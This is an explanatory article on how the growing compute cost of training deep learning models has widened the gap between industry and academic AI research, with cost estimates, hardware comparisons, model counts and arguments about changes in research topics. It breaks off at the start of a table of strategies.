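# How the rising compute costs of deep learning have affected academic AI research

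## What exactly is claimed about academic AI research?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and translation programs. A deep learning system, or model, learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Around 2012, a university researcher with a good desktop computer could compete with anyone in the field. Since then, the largest models have become too expensive for a university group to build, and companies now build nearly all of them. Many researchers argue that, as a result, university groups have largely left large-scale work to industry and turned to smaller projects built around a theory or a new method.

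That account contains several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Telling them apart requires background on what training a model involves and why it costs so much.

### What training costs

A model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. For a language model, the computer takes a passage of text, has the model predict each next word, measures how far off the predictions were, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It then repeats this with the next passage. Large models have billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

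Researchers use "compute" to mean both the amount of arithmetic that deep learning requires and the hardware that does it. They count the arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) argued for counting operations rather than measuring time or electricity, because the count does not depend on which machine is used. Most training happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that became popular for video games and can do many simple calculations at once.

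Training compute usually means the FLOP in the final run, the one that produces the finished model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes two ways to estimate it: count the operations from the model's design, or work backwards from the hardware and the time it ran. For language models there is also a handy rule of about six FLOP per parameter per token. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on AI benchmarks, applies the rule to a model with 4 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens of training text:

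6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (320 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

The paper assumes a GPU that rents for $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Under these assumptions, the whole run costs about $26,000.

Many research groups could afford the $26,000 example run, but the cost rises quickly with model size. *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026) cites the standard finding that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training text, which makes the run four times as expensive. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 13,000 times the compute of the example run, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At the same price per operation, a run of that size would cost about $340 million, but this is only a rough estimate because big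 developers do not pay consumer cloud prices.

The stages of training a language model differ a lot in cost. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge, general body of text. Post-training then adapts it, for instance to follow instructions or reason through mathematics problems. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, puts the full pipeline at about 250,000 GPU hours and €500,000. Post-training took about 4,000 of those hours, less than 2%.

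The share can be much higher. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Roughly 47 of those days went to pre-training and nine to post-training. The developers later continued one part of post-training for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to about $226,000 at the same hourly price. So post-training costs less than pre-training but can still be expensive. It also matters more than it used to, because improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

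Running a finished model costs very little per use because no parameters change. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* estimates that buying half a million mathematics problems with solutions from a leading commercial model would cost about $100. These small costs add up for a company with millions of users, but a researcher can usually afford to put a few thousand short questions to a model.

These prices leave out the runs that nobody hears about. Schwartz and colleagues write the cost of a research result as

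Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training dataset and H the number of experiments that the researchers run to find good settings. H can dwarf everything else. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, went through the logs of a prize-winning project in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Training the model once would have cost $52 to $175 in rented hardware. The project had in fact needed 4,789 training jobs over about six months, at an estimated $103,000 to $350,000. Companies show a similar pattern on a far larger scale, as Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found. A university that could just about pay for one big run would therefore still be a long way from doing research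 at that size.

### How the argument arose

Accounts of deep learning's rising compute costs usually begin with ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, a team from the University of Toronto, won in 2012. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that their program's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The program was a neural network, the type of model that deep learning uses. It had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two consumer GPUs.

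So an academic team, using hardware that a student could buy, convinced the field of the value of compute. The three researchers wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

Developers also bought more chips. Epoch AI found that the training compute of milestone models doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every six months afterwards. Around 2015 or 2016, large corporations began training a separate group of models with 100 to 1,000 times the compute typical at the time. An earlier analysis by Amodei and Hernandez had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months, with a 300,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2018. Many early warnings cited this estimate, which was based on about 15 models. Epoch AI's six-month estimate is based on more than 120 models and still amounts to a fourfold increase every year.

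By 2019, researchers were publicly worrying about what rising compute costs would do to university AI research. Strubell and colleagues wrote that researchers with good ideas but no large-scale compute would be "constrained to focus on different problems". Schwartz and colleagues wanted a field in which an undergraduate with a laptop could still write a paper good enough for a top conference. In September, Steve Lohr of the New York Times reported scientists' fear that AI research would become "a field of haves and have-nots", with university labs among the have-nots (reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun, 2019). Within days, Bradley and Hill (2019) repeated the warning in *AI Research* on behalf of the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for American computing researchers. They asked for public investment of the kind that paid for the Apollo program.

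In 2012, the economist Paula Stephan suggested that expensive equipment could widen the gap between haves and have-nots in any science. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) tested her hypothesis on deep learning and gave the gap its present name, the "compute divide". The paper treated the 2012 ImageNet result as a natural experiment. Hardly anyone had expected GPUs to matter so much, so deep learning was a plausible cause of any change after that year in who published at AI conferences, relative to other computer science conferences. The paper reported that large firms and elite universities had increased their presence at AI conferences, while lower-ranked universities had become less represented.

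Ahmed and Wahed describe a divide between large firms and non-elite universities, with the top 50 universities among those that benefit. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, describe a divide between industry and academia as a whole. Evidence for one divide is not necessarily evidence for the other, because a rich university might maintain its presence at the field's conferences and still be unable to train a model close in size to a company's best.

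### The four links

The full argument is a chain:

1. The cost of leading deep learning research rose faster than academic budgets.
2. Academics therefore do less large-scale work.
3. They turn to smaller projects, led by theory or by method.
4. The change shows in publication and citation data.

Any step in this argument could fail. Costs could exceed academic budgets while academics kept doing large-scale work through company partnerships or on publicly funded machines. Academics could also do less of it for reasons that have little to do with money. In *Choose Your Weapon*, their advice to discouraged colleagues, the professors Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) point out that a doctoral student needs several first-author papers within a few years, while a large project ties up a whole team for months or years and has only one first author. More GPUs would not fix that. So a graph of rising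 costs and falling academic participation cannot show by itself that the costs caused the decline.

Researchers who give up on large-scale training also do not have to turn to theory or small experiments. Togelius and Yannakakis list about a dozen alternatives. A few fit the argument well, such as working on toy problems or small models. Others do not, such as adapting or analysing a model that a company has released, finding a specialised application that industry ignores, or founding a company. Besiroglu and colleagues also describe simultaneous moves toward topics that need less compute and toward open models from industry. *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* does fit the argument. It calls pre-training models of 100 to 500 billion parameters "not pragmatic" for academics and proposes small language models on a testbed that academics can use free of charge.

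Academics' share of papers on large models could fall even if they kept working on the same topics as before, because companies could publish thousands of new papers on these models. Only data on how academics' own research topics changed over time can show whether they moved away from large models.

Publishing less is also different from publishing on other topics. Ahmed and Wahed use a simple model in which an organisation's output increases with its knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. If equipment becomes more important and some universities cannot get it, the model predicts that those universities will fall behind and publish less. The model does not include the choice of topic, which is what Strubell and colleagues were worried about.

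### Theory-led, method-led and small-scale work

The main result of theory-led work is a proof or an explanation. A typical example is a proof of how many steps a training procedure needs to get close to the best answer. Method-led work offers a new algorithm or technique and tests it at small scale, often on a simplified problem, to show that it beats the alternatives.

Small-scale refers only to the amount of compute a project uses. A reasonable ceiling is what an ordinary university group has to itself, which Togelius and Yannakakis put at perhaps a few dozen GPUs. Much work uses far less. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, each in under an hour on one GPU, to test how far such models can settle design questions about large ones. They found that small models can do this if the researcher tunes them very carefully.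 The team needed 256 combinations of settings at each size to get an accurate forecast. Three of the four authors have Meta affiliations. Companies also do small-scale work because it is a cheap way to learn, so such work isn't a reliable sign that an academic has run out of money.

A paper can be about large models without being large-scale work. Strubell and colleagues estimated the cost of training several of the best-known language models of 2019, including OpenAI's GPT-2, which was large for its time at 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each model for at most a day, on a single GPU in all but one case, to measure how much power the hardware drew, and trained none of them in full. They then used the hardware and training times reported by the models' developers to estimate that training GPT-2 would cost between $13,000 and $43,000 in rented computing.

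This makes any retreat harder to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, track how often abstracts contain terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale". That is a sensible way to cover more than a million papers, but a word in an abstract may describe the subject of the research rather than the computing it used.

Counts of models and counts of papers can also give opposite impressions of academia's share of AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, which includes models that set a record, drew many citations or had historical importance. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models added for 2025, and academia produced one. Yet the number of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, and academia produced 68.1% of the 2024 papers with known author affiliations.

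Academia's share of notable models can fall while its number of publications rises, because very few papers introduce a notable model. If universities had built 50 notable models in 2025, that might have added only about 50 papers to the year's total. The academic share can also fall because companies build more models. A professor who abandons plans for a large model and writes three small papers instead lowers academia's share of notable models and raises its number of publications.

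## How wide is the gap in hardware, spending and model size?

Leading models now cost far more than universities can normally spend. The size of the gap between industry and academia depends on what is compared. It ranges from about fivefold for ordinary research projects to more than a thousandfold for the largest machines.

### The price of one large run

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard from November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

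A 2025 model still held this record well into 2026, which is a little surprising. At fivefold annual growth, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP should have followed within a year. The largest runs may have stopped growing so fast, or companies may have trained larger models without announcing them or without publishing enough for Epoch AI to estimate their compute.

Compute is not the same as cost, because chips get cheaper for the work they do. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, worked out the cost of 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023. Each ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models at its release. A developer can use its chips again after a run, so they did not charge the run for the full price of the hardware. They charged it for the value that the hardware lost in the meantime:

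Cost of run ≈ V × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10 + electricity

Here V is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the server and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.14 reflects how quickly newer chips make old ones less valuable. At that rate, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year.

By this method, the cost of a leading run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the most expensive run on the list, at about $40 million. Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs more simply, by multiplying chip-hours by the public price of renting the chips. These estimates were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate.

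The $40 million covers only the final training run and excludes data centre construction, training data and salaries. For four models, Cottier and colleagues made a second estimate that included experiments, failed attempts and research staff. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which raised GPT-4's estimated hardware cost to about $90 million. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of each model's total in this estimate.

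The hardware behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, so a budget of $40 million would not have covered it. A large company can spread the purchase price over many projects and years, while a university would have to find the money up front or rent the hardware.

More recent figures from Epoch AI's dashboard show costs rising even faster, at 3.5 times a year. This roughly fits the dashboard's other figures. If compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance, costs should grow about 3.4 times a year (5 / 1.49).

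Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about twelve times as much as GPT-4. The run took about 246 million chip-hours on H100s, Nvidia chips that companies widely use for training. A calculation from rental prices and another from lost hardware value and electricity both gave this figure. However, both use the same number of chip-hours, which comes partly from vague public statements by xAI, so an error in that number would affect both results.

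Estimates for some other companies are even less certain. Epoch AI rates its compute figures for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as low-precision because it inferred them from the models' benchmark scores. This method assumes that a model with high scores needed a lot of compute, so the estimate would be too high if a company found a way to get the same scores with less.

### What universities have

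*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared high-performance computing at more than 50 American institutions with national facilities and company machines. It included only installations with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 10¹⁴ operations a second. It reports that between 2020 and 2025 capacity grew by 17.8% a year at universities, about 43% at national laboratories and about 78% in industry.

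Small differences in yearly growth add up quickly. Over five years, university capacity would rise 2.3-fold at these rates, national capacity sixfold and industrial capacity almost 18-fold. The ratio of industry to universities would grow by

(1.78 / 1.178)⁵ ≈ 7.9

So whatever the gap was in 2020, it would be about eight times as wide in 2025.

There is some reason to doubt these rates, though. Shu and colleagues give 43% a year for national laboratories but also describe a doubling every 18 months, which would be 59%. Their two example machines, Summit in 2020 (0.20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) and El Capitan in 2024 (1.74 × 10¹⁸), imply about 72% a year. The rates are also based on flagship machines, and a new flagship can raise the top speed without helping the average researcher much.

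The industry figure has a different problem, because computers work much faster on short, imprecise numbers than on long, precise ones. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, while deep learning often needs only 16 or even 8 bits. Shu and colleagues illustrate the growth of industry with Eos, an Nvidia machine, at 18.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. In their own list of the fastest supercomputers, which uses the 64-bit test, Eos is listed at 0.12 × 10¹⁸. The 8-bit figure is about 150 times higher, so comparing one machine's 8-bit speed with another's 64-bit speed can make the gap between them look much larger or smaller than it is.

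The eightfold figure is best read as an illustration, and it may well be too low. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With growth of 17.8% a year at universities, the ratio would widen 22-fold in three years. However, the world total includes chips that academics can rent.

The survey also leaves out some of the computing power academics use. It excludes temporary cloud credits and counts national laboratories separately, although university researchers can apply for time on many of the laboratories' machines. Companies also lend hardware. In late 2024, Amazon announced a cluster of 40,000 of its own AI chips for university labs and other researchers. An academic may therefore have access to much more computing power than their university owns, at least for the length of a grant.

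Some universities have recently made big purchases. Texas A&M (2026) announced in June that its new supercomputer, VISION, ranked 66th in the world, 24 places above the next American university's machine. Shu and colleagues had described the planned purchase as 760 GPUs for $45 million. VISION tripled the university's capacity, but universities typically replace such machines every three to five years. Spread over that time, tripling amounts to growth of 25% to 44% a year, which is more than 17.8% but well below 78%.

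Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has even more GPUs. It had 1,144 in October 2026, including 808 high-end H100s and H200s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Its cluster is among the largest academic ones in the United States. Under the standard rules, each user can use up to 16 GPUs at once, and each account, which several people may share, can use up to 96.

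Those limits matter as much as the total. The table below shows how long various machines would need to train Grok 4 and Olmo 3, the 32-billion-parameter model that took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. The calculation favors universities because it treats every GPU as an H100, ignores memory and network limits, and assumes that the machine does nothing else. The first row shows eight GPUs, the number in a standard Nvidia server.

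| Hardware | GPUs | Time for Grok 4's run | Time for Olmo 3's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 3,500 years | 20 years |
| Kempner, limit per user | 16 | 1,750 years | 10 years |
| Kempner, limit per account | 96 | 290 years | 1.6 years |
| VISION | 760 | 37 years | 75 days |
| Kempner, whole cluster | 1,144 | 25 years | 50 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 (H100 equivalents) | 1 week | 1 hour |

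Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of. The last row gives a sense of its scale, though nobody would spread a run like Olmo 3's over all of it.

Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, the whole Kempner cluster would need two and a half years for the run. Uncertainty about undisclosed training details therefore does not make it plausible that a rich university could build a frontier model. The Olmo column is more encouraging, since it shows that Harvard could train a serious mid-sized model in about seven weeks if everyone else at the institute stopped using the cluster. Under the normal rules, it would take more than a year and a half, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

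Most academics don't have computing resources like the Kempner Institute's. Good data on an ordinary group's hardware are much harder to find than data on flagship machines. Togelius and Yannakakis estimate that such a group has perhaps a few dozen GPUs, which would put it somewhere between the second and third rows. A group with only one server would be worse off.

### What each side spends

Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster, roughly the size of the Kempner Institute's. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, called this a "significant investment for academia". Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which works out to more than $25 million every six hours.

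The comparison is a bit unfair because a company also needs computers to serve its customers, so a single training run is a better yardstick. According to a Yale task force report cited by The Harvard Crimson, $150 million of the Kempner's founding gift was meant for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries. That's $10 million a year, so Grok 4's training run alone would use up 49 years of the budget. The gift to the Kempner, one of the best-equipped academic institutes in the field, came from Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

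Public spending on AI has also been far lower than private spending. In 2021, American government agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to AI and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion, over a hundred times as much as the two combined. Much of the company money went to products and acquisitions, so the gap in research spending must be smaller than that.

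Larger organisations also have more buying power. CASC's *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), from an American coalition for academic computing, argues that universities buy too little to compete with hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The coalition considers it unrealistic for every university to maintain a full range of research computing on its own, and recommends that institutions in a region share resources. Its members run academic computing centres and have an interest in such plans, but the costs support their argument. A one-gigawatt data centre, the size the biggest developers now build, costs about $38 billion before it opens.

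For an individual researcher, however, computing at a university can be cheap. The University of Florida has a cluster with 1,120 GPUs. Shu and colleagues report that a research group there can buy a year's access to one GPU for $260, because the university pays for staff, power and cooling. Renting a GPU for a year at $1.50 an hour, the price in the previous section's example, would cost about $13,000. Groups can also use idle GPUs beyond those they paid for, at low priority. So a researcher at a well-equipped university may easily afford a small project but still be unable to reserve several hundred GPUs for months.

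### Who builds the largest models

The hardware gap shows in who builds large models. Besiroglu and colleagues selected, from about 650 notable models, the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs produced around 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams accounted for around 81%.

The 10% figure understates academics' involvement in these models, since collaborations between companies and universities have produced about a fifth of the large models since 2012. A professor or student on such a team may well do large-scale research, but on a machine the university does not control.

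The imbalance was greater among models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data, as language models do. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industrial labs working alone built 16, and academic institutions working alone built one. The largest model of this kind from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Although the team had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model.

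Industry's lead is even larger when measured by parameters rather than compute. Its share of the ten largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, using three-year averages. In 2021, industry's image classification models had, on average, 29 times as many parameters as academia's.

Parameter counts are a convenient proxy for compute because developers used to publish them, but they are not very exact. A model with 29 times the parameters needs about 29 times the compute if it is trained on the same data, but 29², or about 840, times the compute if the data grow in proportion to the parameters, as developers of language models prefer.

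Parameter count has become a worse stand-in for training compute. Stanford HAI finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while estimated training compute has kept rising. This is partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the counts for several of their most compute-intensive models, so a 2026 ranking by parameters would mostly reflect which companies still report them.

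The definition of a "notable" model also affects the result. Besiroglu and colleagues started from a dataset in which a model could qualify if many people used it or a developer had put it to some prominent use. Most university labs have no customers, so these criteria favour companies. The researchers therefore dropped every model that met only these criteria.

That correction was sensible, but it can't remove all of the bias. A model can still qualify by setting a record, and extra compute is one of the most reliable ways to set one, so the list will tend to favour whoever has the most compute. A university model that scores lower than a larger model on the usual tests may never make the list, even if researchers learn something important about training from it. This matters a lot if someone uses the list to measure who does the most valuable research, but hardly at all if they want to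 know who builds the most powerful models.

Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two sectors and two from other organisations. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42 of the 95. From 2014 to 2025, the leading universities were Tsinghua and Stanford, with 26 notable models each, compared with 191 for Google.

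Academia's 1% share for the year represents a single model, so a few additions would change it noticeably. Additions are likely because Epoch AI, which maintains the list, keeps adding older models, and a 2025 model from a university has had little time to collect citations. Ten more academic models would raise academia's share to about 10%, but industry would still have built more than 80% of the total.

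The gap may be narrower in China. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that Chinese research organisations had built a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry. They point to government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which give researchers unusual amounts of money and compute. This suggests that the divide depends partly on policy, although these labs are not ordinary university departments. The evidence also dates from the early 2020s. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have since become leading developers, and Tsinghua University contributed to only four of the notable models of 2025.

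Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can be used to compare industry and academia without relying on anyone's list of notable models. Across 20 benchmarks in areas such as image recognition, translation and robotics, industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. The change was sharpest in sentiment analysis, where a program judges the emotional tone of a text. Academia led there 77% of the time until 2017 and has not led since 2020.

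These percentages count models built jointly by industry and academia as industry successes, so they overstate how far academics have disappeared from the top. They also show that industry already led on most benchmarks before the very expensive models arrived, so rising costs cannot have created that lead, though they could have widened it.

### The gap between ordinary projects

Very few researchers in companies train frontier models, so comparisons of those models are a poor guide to differences in everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore also looked at papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences. On average, teams with at least one industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams.

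The fivefold figure appears to be based on only about a hundred papers. The caption of their chart mentions 2,333 papers, roughly the size of the whole conference, but according to their description of methods, they drew a random sample of 519 papers and could infer the compute for only 109 models. The papers behind the figure may not be typical, since a team with impressive hardware might be more likely to describe it.

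The figure also measures the machines' theoretical top speed, not how long they ran, so a team that used one GPU for a year would get the same figure as a team that used the same GPU for an afternoon. An academic with even one co-author at Google would count as industry, so part of the difference may reflect which academics had company partners.

A fivefold gap is still far smaller than the one between Harvard's cluster and Colossus 2, which is about 1,300-fold. The averages also don't show the considerable overlap between academic and industry teams. Around 30% of the teams with industry authors had better hardware than the best academic team, but some of the others had similar resources to academics.

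## Why would higher costs change what an academic studies?

A researcher with a fifth of a company's compute could, in principle, study the same questions and publish more slowly. Rising costs would explain a change of topic only if they hurt some kinds of research much more than others.

### When equipment becomes more expensive

Ahmed and Wahed take their model of research output from the economics of science:

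Output = f(knowledge, skills, materials, equipment, effort)

An organisation's output could be the number of papers it publishes. Its inputs include materials, which in deep learning are mostly datasets, and equipment, which is mostly compute. An organisation can also borrow inputs. For example, a university can get access to a company's chips by collaborating with people who work there.

The model predicts that universities will publish less if they can no longer afford the equipment. As evidence, Ahmed and Wahed cite the opposite case of Bitnet, an early computer network that made collaboration cheaper and helped mid-ranked universities more than elite ones. By the same reasoning, more expensive tools may well widen the gap between the two groups.

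The model can also explain a change of topic if we assume, plausibly, that some topics depend on equipment more than others. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) converted the computing reported in papers into hours on a single type of chip. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, was among the topics that used the most computing. A mathematical proof may need no GPUs. So a researcher who wants as many good papers as possible from a fixed budget has a reason to move toward cheaper topics, even if they would rather study something else.

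The price of a single computing operation keeps falling, but the number of operations behind a leading result has risen. According to *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026), a typical research project between 2012 and about 2014 used no more than about eight graphics chips. Eight modern chips can do far more, so an academic still working on the questions of 2014 could do that work more easily now. Cost becomes a problem when they want to study current models.

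### What eight GPUs can do

Suppose a group has one server with eight GPUs, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. That is more than many academics have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

In 90 days, the server can perform

8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10²² FLOP

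By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes

6 × 10⁹ × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The group can therefore train about 200 such models, at a little over ten hours each. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text is a different matter:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This single run would keep the server busy for about 62 years.

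Swiss universities have trained a model of this size. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs at the national supercomputing centre. The run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, eight GPUs would need about 86 years, so the estimate of 62 years is optimistic.

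Apertus also comes in an 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the same amount of text. It is small by current standards, but training it would still take the eight-GPU server about seven years.

### From cost to choice of topic

The large run costs as much as 52,500 of the small ones. If the group had only half the money it needed, it could still run 100 small experiments, but a large run would produce a weaker model, which may not answer the original question. Togelius and Yannakakis compare a $50,000 cloud budget with an OpenAI project in which a program learned to craft a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. Training took nine days on 720 GPUs and cost a few hundred thousand dollars, more than even prestigious American and European grants can support for one experiment.

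A group that does find the money for one large run has no money left for a second attempt. Suppose each experiment has an independent 2% chance of leading to a good paper. The chance that at least one of 200 experiments succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A single run has a 2% chance of success. A large run would have to be much more likely to succeed, or lead to a much better paper, to be worth the risk.

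Developers reduce the risk of large training runs by testing their ideas on small models first. The Apertus team tried out its design at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it made training 30% to 40% more efficient, before training the larger models. A group with one server can run the small tests but can't train the larger models, so its readers may reasonably wonder whether a technique that helps a small model would help one 70 times the size. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how performance depends on model size, data and compute, recommends testing such relationships again in each new setting. Lourie and colleagues' forecasts from tiny models suggest that careful tuning can sometimes get around the problem. Still, it is safer for a small group to choose work whose results don't depend on scale, such as a proof or a method for models that run on phones.

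Reviewers can push in the same direction. If a paper claims to beat the best existing method, a reviewer may ask for a comparison with that method, however large its model. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 natural language processing researchers in July 2021. About 30% said that reviewers had asked them for experiments they could not afford, and about two thirds of those who answered a follow-up question thought the criticism was unjustified. Researchers in companies reported such requests too, and the difference between sectors was not significant.

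In the same survey, 57% had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year because they lacked compute, while 36% reported no such problem. Researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but also the least trouble running their experiments. They may have chosen projects that suited their hardware. If so, surveys like this will understate how much cost affects what researchers study, because a researcher who has already switched to work that needs less compute no longer feels short of it.

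Large projects also fit badly with a doctoral student's need for first-author papers within a few years. Apertus suggests that a project can partly solve this problem by giving many students something of their own to publish. Its report names about 100 people, but it also lists about 20 separate papers from related work on topics such as training data, memorisation and optimisation methods.

The people who keep the machines running are harder to reward. Coles and colleagues report that a new mathematical function in the Apertus design stopped the training program from running with some software versions. Engineers at the supercomputing centre wrote new GPU code to fix this, then made the code about 20% faster. Software loading time, normally negligible, became a problem across thousands of GPUs. At one point, web crawling by the centre's users resembled a cyberattack and set off alarms at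 internet providers.

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academic groups often lack engineers for this kind of work because individuals or small teams do most doctoral research. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared 100 popular academic code repositories with 100 that had at least one industry author. The academic projects had about 17 main contributors on average, and the others had about 29. A university that bought thousands of GPUs would therefore still need to hire people to run them and offer those people a career.

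### Does hardware decide which ideas win?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, academics have more reason to worry about compute, because clever ideas usually can't make up for having less of it.

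Sutton's argument is discouraging for an academic whose new method builds in knowledge of a problem, because the method may help for a few years and then lose to something simpler with more compute. But the argument is about the falling price of computation, which also helps universities. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the rate given in the previous section, a server of the same price could do the 62-year run in 90 days about 14 years from now, though that's too late for a doctoral student. The essay also doesn't imply that only rich organisations can invent general methods, though they will find it easier to show that a method works at scale.

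*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) disputes both that scale drives improvement and that all interesting problems need large models.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. Neural networks became successful only after researchers began to train them on GPUs. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

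Hooker worries that current chips favour the methods already in use. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, were meant to handle rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. No one knows whether they would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips optimised for transformers, the dominant design for language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

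*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) responds that researchers can also influence hardware, for example by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. This may work for some groups, but Hooker puts the cost of developing a new generation of chips at $30 million to $80 million. So most academics will have to use what companies build for their own purposes.

If Hooker is right, academics could just as easily move toward the methods companies already use as turn to small or unusual projects, because the companies' methods run best on the GPUs that everyone has.

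Hooker has since argued that bigger models are not always better. One of her examples, repeated in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Smaller models like this help people who want to run a model more than people who want to train one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model, such as the smaller Apertus, can still take a single server years.

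### The alternatives and what they cost

Togelius and Yannakakis describe 13 ways in which an academic could respond. The table summarises them along with their main drawbacks.

| Strategy | What the researcher gives up or risks |
|---|---|
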